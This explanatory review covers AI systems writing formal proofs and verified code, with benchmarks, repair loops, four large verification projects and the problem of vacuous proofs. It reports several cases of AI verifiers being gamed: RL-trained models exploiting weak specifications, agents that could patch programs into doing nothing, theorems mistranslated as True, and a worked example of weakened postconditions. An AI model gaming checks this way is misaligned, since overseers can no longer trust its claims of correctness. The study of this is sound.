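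The developers used Lean to prove that a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing the protocol, that an honest provider can always produce a proof, and that the proof reveals nothing about the weights. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* explains that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code), and that the developers do not promise that all three agree. The system has a slow verifier in Lean, proved to accept only what the theorem covers, and a fast one in C++ for daily use. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but such testing does not amount to a refinement proof.

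No part of the program that generates the proofs has been formally verified. A fault in it could not make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could stop an honest provider from producing a proof or reveal something about the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the time taken to generate a proof could also leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left out of scope.

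The protocol also describes a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, whereas commercial services normally use rounded decimals (floating-point numbers). Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers generated in the usual way matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. Song (2026), who proposes a rival design in *FlashProve-Next*, considers this a more fundamental problem than the large amount of computing needed to generate the proofs, because an honest provider may be unable to prove the answer it gave.

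### Proof as evidence for certification

Regulators accept proofs as evidence, with conditions. Aircraft software normally has to meet the DO-178C standard, and its supplement DO-333 explains how a developer may use formal methods to replace some of the usual reviews and tests. The developer has to show that the method is sound and justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the proven property still holds in the compiled code. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about a model can't show that the model matches the machine.

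Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven assurance levels. The top two require a formal model of the product's security policy. Level 7 also requires a formal description of the overall design and a proof that it matches the formal specification. No level requires a proof about the source code, so seL4's proof goes further than the standard in this respect. But evaluators also examine things the proof doesn't cover, such as how the developer controls changes and delivers the product to customers.

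## How AI systems write proofs, and how often they succeed

An AI system that produces verified software may have to write the specification, the code and the proof, or only some of these. Its success rate depends heavily on what it receives ready-made. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with agreed rules for scoring, set three different tasks:

- Proof only. The system receives a specification and finished code, and adds invariants, assertions and lemmas until the verifier accepts the program. It may not change the specification or the code.
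- Code and proof. The system receives a formal specification and writes a program with a proof. If the proof gets stuck, it may change the program. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, call this vericoding, as opposed to "vibe coding" from a loose description in English.
- Specification, code and proof. The system receives only a description in English and has to work out what a correct result is.

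### Generate, check, repair

Most systems work in a loop. The version that Bursuc and colleagues used goes like this:

1. A program builds a prompt from the specification and marks the gaps where code or proof is missing.
2. The model writes text for each gap.
3. The program inserts the text into the file and searches it for ways around the checker, such as an "assume" statement.
4. The verifier checks the whole file. If it accepts the file and step 3 found nothing suspicious, the system has solved the task.
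5. Otherwise the program sends the file and the error messages back to the model and asks for a corrected version. After a fixed number of attempts, usually five, the task counts as a failure.

Suppose the task is to prove the Dafny routine that finds the largest element of an array, and the model starts with these invariants:

```
invariant 1 <= i < a.Length
invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
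```

Dafny reports two errors, both for the first line. The invariant may be false when the loop starts, because i starts at 1, which is the length of a one-element array. An iteration may also make it false, because the last one raises i to a.Length. Both errors concern the upper bound, so the model changes < to <=.

The next check produces a new error: Dafny cannot prove the postcondition that m occurs in the array. The first check had hidden this problem. When the loop stops, i is at least a.Length, which contradicted the original invariant, and any postcondition follows from a contradiction. Dafny identifies the postcondition that it could not prove, and neither invariant states where m came from. The model therefore adds a third one, and Dafny accepts the program:

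```
invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
```

Repairing a failed proof works much better than starting again. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026) tested this on 200 proof-only tasks in Verus. GPT-5.5 solved 20.5% of the tasks with ten independent attempts at each and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair. Later rounds helped less, with the second adding 7 percentage points and the tenth only 1.5.

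The loop can also lead to invariants that are harder to guess. One VeriContest problem reverses the digits of a number. The code keeps the remaining digits in cur and the digits reversed so far in res. For 123, the pair (cur, res) goes through (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows the main invariant that Claude Opus 5.5 found, which is that continuing the reversal from the current pair always gives the final answer. This holds for all four pairs, and when cur reaches 0, res is the answer. The proof took about two minutes, three official checks and 150 lines of Lean.

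Error messages are less useful when the mistake is in a definition that Lean accepts. In 2025, a researcher at Galois had Claude Code formalise an old paper on concurrent programs. Claude Code could correct most of its errors with a little guidance. The mistakes that caused the most trouble were rare misunderstandings that produced no error message. The agent wrote them into comments and later relied on those comments.

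### Finding the missing fact

A proof can fail even when all the invariants are right, because the verifier does not apply some simple fact. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives the example of a routine that counts how often a value occurs in an array. Its invariant describes the count in a[..i], the first i elements. When the loop ends, this becomes a[..a.Length], while the postcondition is about the whole array, a[..]. These are equal, but Dafny does not use this fact until someone adds an assertion stating it.

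DafnyPro gives the model eight general hints of this kind and lets it choose the relevant ones. It also deletes invariants that Dafny cannot show to be preserved, in case the proof works without them, and rejects any answer that changes the original code. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, DafnyPro solved 86% of the 782 proof-only tasks in the DafnyBench benchmark, 16 percentage points more than the same model without these additions. The hints contributed about 10 points and the deletions about 3.

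In a large project, the missing fact may be a lemma in another file. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tests this with 500 Lean proofs from real projects and their surrounding files. Coding agents can search such files. The Galois researcher found Claude Code noticeably better at proving once it had a tool for searching the code and inspecting unfinished proofs. If the lemma does not exist yet, an agent can write it. Spiwack found this the most remarkable part of his experiment, because traditional proof automation only reports an error and leaves the programmer to write the lemma.

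### Dividing the work among agents

A common way to prove a hard theorem is to split it into lemmas, prove them separately, and split again any lemma that resists. But a lemma may resist because it is false or because the whole plan is wrong, and then further splitting is a waste of effort. Li, Shui and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, describe a system for Lean, developed largely at AWS, that tries to find out why a proof failed. It has four kinds of worker agents:

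- Provers try to prove individual lemmas. A prover that fails reports what it tried and what it lacked. If it thinks the lemma is false, it supplies a counterexample that it has checked in Lean.
- Planners split a lemma into smaller ones.
- Explorers look for a different plan.
- Implementers write the code if the task does not supply it, and test it against the specification.

A coordinator agent reads all the reports and decides what to do next. It can send a prover back with advice, correct a false lemma, or discard part of the plan, including lemmas already proved.

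One task was to implement the push-relabel algorithm, which calculates how much can flow through a network. The specification differed from the textbook definition in how it treated a connection listed twice. Claude Opus 5 wrote the standard algorithm, which passed every test. During the proof, a worker found a network on which the code violated the specification. The coordinator sent this counterexample to the implementer, and MAESTRO then proved the revised code correct.

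MAESTRO's overall gain on software is small because ordinary coding agents already do so well. On *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of 77 classical algorithms that includes push-relabel, ordinary agents solved 69 to 71 tasks and MAESTRO solved 75 or 76. The difference is larger in research-level mathematics. On 100 advanced algebra problems, Claude Fable 5 proved 77 as an ordinary agent, 76 with a system that only split lemmas, and 91 with MAESTRO. The gain in algebra therefore seems to come from MAESTRO's coordination. Li and colleagues did not report the same three-way comparison for programs.

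### The verifier as a source of reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A verifier can provide the scores without human labelling. This is attractive because models have few verified programs to learn from. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 779 search results for Dafny on the code-sharing website GitHub, compared with more than five million repositories for popular languages such as Java and Python.

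Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained open models to write verified Dafny programs in this way. The training method generates several answers to each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to exploit weak specifications, which let programs pass the verifier without solving the problem. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and, during training, gave the model the verifier's errors and another attempt. On the remaining tasks, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

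Small models can also learn from larger ones. Banerjee and colleagues trained two small models on 31,000 examples from larger models' attempts, including failed ones. The bigger of the two, with 14 billion parameters (learned numbers), solved about 70% of 197 DafnyBench programs it had not seen in training. Training on explanations of the verifier's errors slightly lowered its success rate on the first attempt but raised its success rate after five attempts.

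### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The vericoding benchmark of September 2025 is a useful baseline. It has 12,504 specifications, and the main results cover about 6,900 of them. The reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

The same problem affects the reported rise from 68% to 96% on DafnyBench in a little over a year, because the first figure is for one model and the second is for seven models combined. The best single model in 2025 solved 89%, which is still a large improvement.

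| Benchmark | What the system receives | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, 782 programs | Specification and code | 68% (June 2024) | 89% (September 2025) |
| VERINA, 189 Lean tasks | Specification | 25%, nine models combined (September 2025) | 100%, each of four agents (October 2026) |
| AlgoVeri, 77 algorithms | Specification | 84% (published May 2026) | 99% (October 2026) |
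| VeriContest, about 1,000 Rust problems | Specification and code | 14%, one attempt (May 2026) | 100%, up to 40 checks (October 2026) |
| VeriContest | Description in English | 7%, one attempt (May 2026) | |

The 189 tasks in *VERINA* (2025) are also part of the Lean vericoding set, and they show how quickly the baseline went out of date. In 2025 the nine models together solved a quarter of them. In Li and colleagues' 2026 tests, four ordinary coding agents each solved all 189 without MAESTRO or web access. The improvement is only partly due to better models. The 2025 models had five attempts and saw error messages in between, while the 2026 agents could run Lean and search its library as they worked. Both tests supplied the specification. Another benchmark, VeriBench, has 113 tasks in which the system must turn Python files into verified Lean programs.

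The highest VeriContest score comes from Asymptotic, a company that sells the verifier used in the test. Its tool translates Rust code and Verus specifications into Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, 71% of them at the first official check. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Lean's kernel checked every proof, but it cannot check the translation. Tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications, and an AI agent reviewed the others, some only by sample. The translated code gave the same results as the original in 19,555 test cases from 105 of the problems.

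The company also tested Opus 5.5 on the benchmark's original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten. Some of the answers may have been in its training data, because those proofs had been public since May. It could not have copied Lean proofs of the theorems, because none existed, but it might have reused an invariant from its training data.

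Cheaper models do almost as well. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort for about 50 cents each, while the older Haiku 4.5 proved none.

### Why English is a harder starting point

*VerifyThisBench* (2025) warned that success rates of up to 97.8% on separate parts of verification did not show that a model could do the whole job. VeriContest makes it possible to compare the parts with the whole. About 70% of its problems come from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and the rest from programming contests. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models, had these success rates with one attempt at each task:

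| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Code from English | 97.5% |
| Specification from English | 57.2% |
| Proof from specification and code | 13.8% |
| All three from English | 6.8% |

Much of the drop comes from multiplying the success rates of the three parts. If success on each part were independent, GPT-5.5 would complete all three in 7.7% of cases (0.975 × 0.572 × 0.138). The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.7 gives 3.3%, close to its actual rate of 3.6%. In May 2026, the proof was the main obstacle. If every proof had succeeded, the calculation for GPT-5.5 would give about 56%, and the specification would account for nearly all the remaining failures.

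Specifications also have no equivalent of the repair loop. A verifier can report a failed proof to the model, but it can't detect that a specification leaves out something the user wanted. To score the models, Xie and colleagues needed reference specifications written with expert help, as well as thousands of test cases, including wrong outputs that a complete specification should reject.

Even the reference specifications had gaps at first. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a value in a sorted array, or −1 for both if the value is absent. An early version of its specification wrongly allowed the answer [−9, −8], and the tests exposed the error. Someone who asks for a new program in English has no reference specification or test suite to compare against.

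Models also seem less familiar with formal specifications than with English. When GPT-5.5 had to write code from a specification alone, its success rate fell from 97.5% to 77.4%. Models often copied Verus's mathematical number types, which exist only for specifications and proofs, into code that was supposed to run. Xie and colleagues suggest that training data contains many programming problems in English but few formal specifications with matching code.

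Erfan and colleagues also asked for all three parts, in Dafny, and report a much higher success rate. Their best model, Gemma 4-31B, reached 90.9%, but the test had only 11 problems, of which it solved 10. The model also received the outline of the routine and could use the verifier's feedback. When models had to work from the description alone, nearly all attempts failed.

### Is it worth the trouble?

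Kleppmann bases his prediction that AI will make formal verification mainstream on two claims about the effort involved. In December 2025, extrapolating from agents' progress, he expected them to write proofs without expert guidance within a few years. He also claims that specifications are much quicker to write than proofs. If both are true, he thinks programmers could stop reading generated code, just as they do not read the machine code from a compiler. He expects culture, more than technology, to become the limiting factor.

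The first claim has held up well for small programs. Asymptotic's run cost $1,792 for 1,007 problems averaging about 37 lines of code, or around 5 cents per line. seL4's proofs took half a working day per line. The comparison strongly favors AI, because the contest problems are short and separate, and experts had already prepared the specifications. Because the specifications were supplied, the results also provide little evidence about the second claim.

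Spiwack bases his doubts on a single project, but one in which he had to write the specification himself. He estimates that he would have finished sooner by writing the program by hand, though he did not write a second version to compare. Galois reached a similar verdict on its own project in 2025. Such impressions can be wrong. The Galois post cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

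The claim that proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the code is also a rough guess. Spiwack usually went through a week's allowance of model output in less than two days, and nearly all of it seemed to go on proofs, but he did not know how large the allowance was. Whether proofs are affordable also depends on the price of the code. If the code costs a few cents, a proof at that ratio costs a few dollars.

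His other objection would remain even if proofs were free. The proof file grew to more than 7,000 lines, and he lost track of what was in it. When the agent took a long time, he did not know how to help because he could not tell whether the agent was lost or the proof was badly organised. Programmers who write proofs by hand notice a bad design because it makes their work harder. When an agent writes the proofs, a bad design still wastes time and money, but the programmer does not experience the difficulty that would prompt them to fix it.

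Kleppmann and Spiwack agree that proofs are getting easier to produce, and Spiwack thinks agents are already clearly useful for repairing proofs after the code changes. They disagree mainly about how much work remains once proofs are easy to produce. Results on contest problems cannot settle this, and Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how far their results apply to customers' code, where someone first has to write the specification.

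## Verifying real software with AI agents: four projects

Between September and November 2026, four groups reported AI-written proofs about software far larger than a contest problem. Agents wrote nearly all the proofs, so the projects differ mainly in where the specification came from. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, generated their specification from existing tests. Microsoft transcribed public standards, and Google DeepMind turned the security goals of the Signal messaging protocol into formal statements. CompCert4Lean translated the statements of an older proof.

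### Fuzz tests as theorems

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and reports any that crash it. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Each library comes with a fuzz harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library, for instance as a file to decompress. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude used such harnesses to prove security properties of 123 libraries for every input up to a certain size.

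Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, who work at the National University of Singapore and were not part of the project, explain the procedure:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that stop the program when it misuses memory or does something to which C assigns no meaning.
2. A tool combines this program with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
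3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and the agent proves that one.

An agent could cheat in the last step by changing the program so that it does almost nothing. The project therefore penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs and audits every patch.

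The theorem is that the program ends normally, with no memory error or failed assertion, for every input smaller than 64 MB. This holds whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever it places the program in memory. Some harnesses test for more than crashes. One kind compresses the input, decompresses the result and fails if the data has changed, so a proof about it also shows that decompression restores the original data for every input within the limit.

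Claude proved such theorems for 239 harnesses. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). People need to read very little of this, but they have to trust the harnesses, the theorem statements, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq, and the computer that runs it.

The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs. The news site RBC-Ukraine lists several, including a fault in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination a fuzzer is unlikely to try. Where Claude patched a library, the theorem is about the patched version, so it doesn't apply to users who don't have the patch.

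The proofs apply only under their stated conditions. The models cover only single-threaded programs, so the proofs do not rule out faults that appear when two threads use a library at once, such as both finding a lock free before either one sets it. The models also cover only statically linked programs, which contain all their library code in one file, and not applications that load a shared copy of the library when they start. The Linux model defines which answers the operating system may give to a request, and the proof covers all of those answers but nothing that a real system does outside the model. Most people run these libraries on Intel or Arm processors, where the machine code is different and sometimes comes from different source code. For them, the proof is good evidence about the shared source code, but it does not guarantee that the copy on their machine is correct.

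Lim and colleagues have a more basic objection: a fuzz harness usually makes one fixed series of calls to the library, so the proof covers only that series. They illustrate this with a made-up library that reads a stream of data in pieces. It keeps the size of the stream in cap and the current position in pos. When a program asks for len bytes, the library should reduce the request to what is left:

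```
faulty:   if len > cap        then len := cap
correct:  if len > cap - pos  then len := cap - pos
```

The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. Because pos is 0 during the first read, both versions behave the same and the proof succeeds. But an ordinary program may make two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte stream. The second read starts at position 40 and ends at 80, which is 16 bytes past the end.

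To find out how much this matters in practice, they looked at 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. On average, only 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs appear by name in its harness. The share is 58% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. This measure leaves out functions that the named ones call internally, which the proof can also cover. However, a harness may call a named function in only one way.

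Their alternative is a harness that reads its input as a list of instructions, such as opening a stream, reading a given number of bytes, or closing the stream. It skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof about this harness would cover every program that follows the rules. An AI workflow wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries, and they refer to 89.3% of the functions on average. Lim and colleagues published them without proofs, as a challenge to others. The proofs would be harder because the series of calls can be any length, so the prover needs an invariant that every call preserves, such as pos never exceeding cap.

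Someone also has to review the new harnesses, because each one is now a specification. Lim and colleagues found this easy for most libraries. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each has more than 2,000 functions, and a harness for either would be too large to review properly.

### Cryptographic standards in Lean

Microsoft had a better source for its specifications, because SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux, implements algorithms that public standards describe step by step. Microsoft is gradually moving SymCrypt from C to Rust. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs covering 16,680 lines of Rust. The theorems state that if a caller meets a function's preconditions, the function returns the result the standard prescribes and never panics (Rust's term for stopping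 because of an error).

Experts and agents translate each standard into Lean line by line. They keep its loops, where a mathematician would prefer a shorter formula, so that a reviewer can compare the two texts. The team runs the Lean version on the official examples to test it. They also prove facts that the standards state without proof. For example, decryption very rarely fails in ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers, and the team proved the published limit on how often this happens.

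The SHA-3 standard defines how to compute a short fingerprint of a complete message, but SymCrypt also accepts a message in pieces, which the standard does not cover. The team therefore added ghost state that records all the bytes received so far, and proved that the final fingerprint is the one the standard prescribes for those bytes as a single message.

Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean functions, and the agents prove theorems about these. One small example computes the remainder of x after division by 3,329 without using a division instruction, which would be slow:

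```
quotient = (x * 1290168) >> 32
x = x - quotient * 3329
```

The operation >> 32 divides by 2³² and drops the remainder, and 1,290,168 is 2³² divided by 3,329, rounded up. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671. The precondition requires x to be less than 6,658. In Lean, the translated function returns either a number or a failure, and any overflow counts as a failure. Lean's automation has to show that the second multiplication does not overflow, that the subtraction does not go below zero, and that the result is the correct remainder. If the programmer had rounded the constant down, the code would return 3,329 instead of 0 for x = 3,329. It would be wrong for only this one of the 6,658 permitted inputs, so a few tests would probably miss the error, but the proof would fail.

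The agents first write a theorem for every Rust function and leave all the proofs for later. People review the main theorems before anyone starts proving them. While the agents write the proofs, they may not change the specifications, the axioms or the Rust code without human approval.

The core specifications have 2,827 lines and the proofs have 124,777, or about 7.5 lines of proof for each line of Rust. Another 51,688 lines consist of theorem statements, lemmas and definitions, of which reviewers need to read only the main theorems. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a dashboard that shows each theorem with its assumptions, so that a programmer can spot a weak statement or a wrong precondition without opening Lean.

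The team took about six months to verify ML-KEM's fast method for multiplying polynomials. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalise, write and verify a whole new algorithm, and people needed a few days to review it. Ho and colleagues do not derive a productivity figure from these times because both the tools and the agents changed so much in between.

Their proof covers the Rust code but not the compiled program, so they trust the Rust compiler, as well as Aeneas and the program that prepares code for it. They also trust native evaluation, the Lean feature that Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on. Fast cryptographic code uses special processor instructions, which the team had to model by hand from the manufacturers' manuals. They wrote 122 of the models as ordinary code, which they could test against real processors, and stated the other 11 as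 axioms. The theorems do not cover timing leaks, which Microsoft tests for separately in the compiled programs.

About 7,400 of the 16,680 lines belong to experimental algorithms that Microsoft does not ship with SymCrypt, and nearly 2,000 are the models of processor instructions. Microsoft's first public release covers SHA-3 and ML-KEM, which are already in the preview versions of Windows. The verification found minor flaws in the Rust code.

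### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code on 10 November 2026. It went further than Microsoft by proving security properties as well as correct calculation, and by proving them about machine code. The program was libsignal, the library that contains Signal's own implementation of its protocol, compiled for Linux on 64-bit Arm processors (AArch64).

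Libnanews' *Signal* describes the parts of the protocol that the proof covers. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then gives each message a new key. Nobody can work out old keys from later ones, so a thief who copies today's keys cannot read last week's messages. Both phones also keep mixing in new secrets, so the conversation becomes private again once the thief has lost access. The theorem is roughly that the machine code keeps messages secret and authentic against the attacker described in the specification, including messages sent before and after a temporary theft of keys.

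This rests on assumptions about the low-level cryptography, which the proof represents by contracts that state what each component does without examining its code. A mistake in a routine behind a contract could therefore break Signal's security without contradicting the theorem. The mathematical problems that protect the keys also have to be as hard as cryptographers believe. For example, PQXDH is designed to keep messages secret from an attacker with a quantum computer, but it still relies on a classical assumption to confirm who is at the other end.

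DeepMind's researchers wrote the specifications with several AI models, and according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that just over 1.2 million lines of the Lean code are about the protocol and 5.3 million connect it to the machine instructions. Gemini-based agents wrote the proofs in four weeks.

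According to a press account in Libnanews, the result depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of how the machine works. These are not the 1% of the code that agents marked for human review, which would be 65,000 of the 6.5 million lines. If the figure is right, the trusted part is only 0.4% of the total, but still nearly ten times as long as SymCrypt's core specifications.

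The researchers also tested whether their specifications were strong enough to exclude real faults. They put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. A proof of insecurity is more informative than a failed attempt to prove security, because an agent can fail for many reasons. But the test covered only two bugs, both known in advance, and the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

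Some press reports claim more than the theorem proves. Tom's Hardware concludes that Signal is safe, and ETV Bharat's headline extends the result to WhatsApp, which uses the same protocol. The proof covers only one library in one compiled form, not the Signal app around it, other companies' versions, or the phone itself, where an attacker could read messages off the screen.

Signal's previous efforts to verify parts of its code made DeepMind's analysis faster, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The article also reports that DeepMind did not disclose the cost but is publishing the specification and proof so others can recheck them. A separate project, Signal Shot, plans to verify the Rust source instead. According to the slides *signal shot pre launch*, it will translate the code with Aeneas, as Microsoft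 did for SymCrypt.

### A verified compiler moves to Lean

CompCert is a C compiler that Leroy and colleagues proved correct in Rocq. The CompCert4Lean team therefore started with a complete specification and proof, but Lean cannot read Rocq definitions or proofs. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed many coding agents at once and moved the core of the compiler to Lean in about six weeks. The corresponding Rocq files have 149,038 lines. The theorem is still that the assembly code does only what the C program allows, as long as that program has no undefined behaviour.

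The agents translated the compiler itself, the formal meaning of each language it uses, and the statements of the theorems. Rocq proofs depend on Rocq's own tactics and libraries, so the agents could not translate them in the same way and had to prove all 4,908 recorded obligations again in Lean. They also had to change some definitions. For instance, CompCert represents the behaviour of a program that runs forever as an infinite list of events, a kind of data Lean does not support directly.

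The main danger was mistranslated statements. To let many agents work in parallel, Wang and colleagues had them translate definitions and statements first and leave most of the proofs for later. Other agents then compared the result with the Rocq original. Their first audit found that 1,091 theorem statements had been translated as True, which needs no real proof, even though everything had compiled. Without the audit, the project could have ended with valid proofs of these theorems that established nothing. The project went through 11 full rounds of such reviews, but a few faulty definitions were still found only during the proof work.

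Wang and colleagues count 1,071 times a person instructed the agents. Most of these instructions concerned how the work was organised, and only three gave technical direction. The expert's knowledge still mattered, because someone had to decide how to divide the compiler into 166 units and when a translation was good enough to build on. The agents also benefited from being able to look up Leroy's solution to each problem.

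The theorem does not cover reading the source text and working out the types, or the assembling and linking that produce an executable file. The port supports only x86-64 processors and relies on new, unverified code to pass data between the Lean compiler and CompCert's existing front end. Nobody has proved in a proof assistant that the Lean and Rocq versions mean the same thing. The evidence that they do is strong, but it consists of reviews and tests. For 18,807 C programs, both compilers produced identical intermediate code after all nine stages that Wang and colleagues compared.

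They then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours in each system to improve the compiler. Every change had to preserve the correctness theorem, so nobody had to check by hand that the compiler still translated programs correctly. On a set of 29 small programs, those compiled by the improved Lean version ran 11.7% faster than those compiled by the original CompCert, compared with 2.3% for the improved Rocq version. These figures include differences that existed before the agent started, and the agent made only one attempt in each system, so they are weak evidence that Lean suits agents better.

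### Costs and common features

| | Anthropic and Theorem | SymCrypt | AlphaProof Code | CompCert4Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 239 harnesses never crash on inputs under 64 MB | Rust code gives the results in the standards and never panics | libsignal's machine code keeps messages secret and authentic | Assembly code does only what the C program allows |
| Source of the specification | Existing fuzz harnesses and Theorem's models | Public standards; experts reviewed the Lean version | Signal's security goals; experts reviewed every specification | CompCert; agents translated it and audited the translation |
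| Main assumptions | Models of RISC-V and Linux | Rust compiler, Aeneas, models of special instructions | Models of Arm and Linux, contracts for low-level cryptography | Meaning of C and assembly, unverified front end, assembler and linker |
| Proof | 180 million lines of Rocq | 125,000 lines of Lean | 6.5 million lines of Lean | 4,908 obligations in Lean |
| Time | | About a week per new algorithm, plus a few days of review | Four weeks | Six weeks |
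| Checks besides the kernel | Audit of patches; outside study of the harnesses | Official test examples | Two old bugs put back | Comparison with CompCert on 18,807 programs |

The saving in human work is easiest to estimate for SymCrypt. FrodoKEM, one of the new algorithms, has 1,337 lines of Rust. If the review, which took a few days, lasted three, one person could cover about 450 lines a day, compared with two lines a day for the proof of seL4. This estimate excludes the years researchers spent on Lean and Aeneas. The six weeks for CompCert4Lean are also very short compared with the person-years spent on the original CompCert, but Leroy and his colleagues had to invent the proof.

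Computing costs are harder to compare. Asymptotic's 5 cents per line came from short contest programs, for which the agents proved theorems about source code. Proofs about machine code are much longer. A Rocq proof of the typical length in Anthropic's project would have 150 lines for each of cJSON's roughly 4,000 lines, 20 times the ratio for SymCrypt. Lim and colleagues list a lower cost of generating these proofs among the improvements needed before verification can become routine. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to lower the cost.

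In all four projects, experts had settled what to prove before the agents did most of the proving. Even Anthropic's automatic specifications depended on harnesses that programmers had already written and on Theorem's models of the processor and operating system. The programs also suit the method, because a compression library, a cipher and a compiler have clear inputs and outputs, and people largely agree on what a correct result is.

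The agents could also build on much earlier human work, including OSS-Fuzz, the published standards, Lean's mathematical library, Signal's own verification and CompCert. They needed more help when they had less earlier work to follow. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel on RISC-V with AI agents* (2026) describes a proof about a small operating system. The researchers asked an agent to change the specifications to describe a process moving from one processor core to another. The agent began rewriting every specification and proof and never finished.

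For the file system, the agents found invariants that were strong enough to show that the kernel would not crash, but too weak to connect the blocks on the disk with the files and directories they were supposed to hold. The researchers had to restructure the specifications themselves, and succeeded on the third attempt.

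## Proofs that succeed but say too little

The agents' first invariants for the xv6 file system were true but too weak to be useful. A complete and valid proof can have the same fault. It is called vacuous when the statement it proves is too weak to establish anything useful about the program.

The routine that finds the largest element of an array had two postconditions: no element exceeds the result, and the result occurs in the array. Suppose an AI system replaces both with the requirement that the result is not negative, and puts this into a predicate, which is a named condition:

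```
predicate MaxCorrect(a: array<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(a, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this program, which returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] instead of 7. Dafny would reject the correct routine with the same postcondition, because the largest element of [−5, −2] is negative. Someone who sees only the name MaxCorrect and Dafny's approval could easily believe the program finds the maximum.

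### Three questions about a verified program

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" figure mixes up the answers to three questions:

- Did the verifier accept the program?
- Does the proof refer to the intended specification?
- Does that specification express the requirement?

For the program above, the answers are yes, yes and no. Without its "ensures" line, the proof would not refer to the specification, so even a perfect definition of MaxCorrect would make no difference. Dafny would still check that the routine ends and never reads outside the array, but a routine that just returns 0 would pass both checks.

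To see how far the answers can differ, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a 2025 pipeline in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They kept the original prompt, used Claude Opus 4.7, and generated ten solutions for each problem in three sets of Python exercises. They then checked automatically for at least one postcondition that names a predicate or function from the separate specification.

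| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted solutions with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Accepted solutions that refer to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted solutions had no postcondition. The prompt probably explains this better than any attempt to cheat. Its example routine has no postcondition either, and it puts the expected results into "expect" statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The programs were mostly right, since 92.6% of the HumanEval solutions passed the basic tests, but the proofs added little to that evidence.

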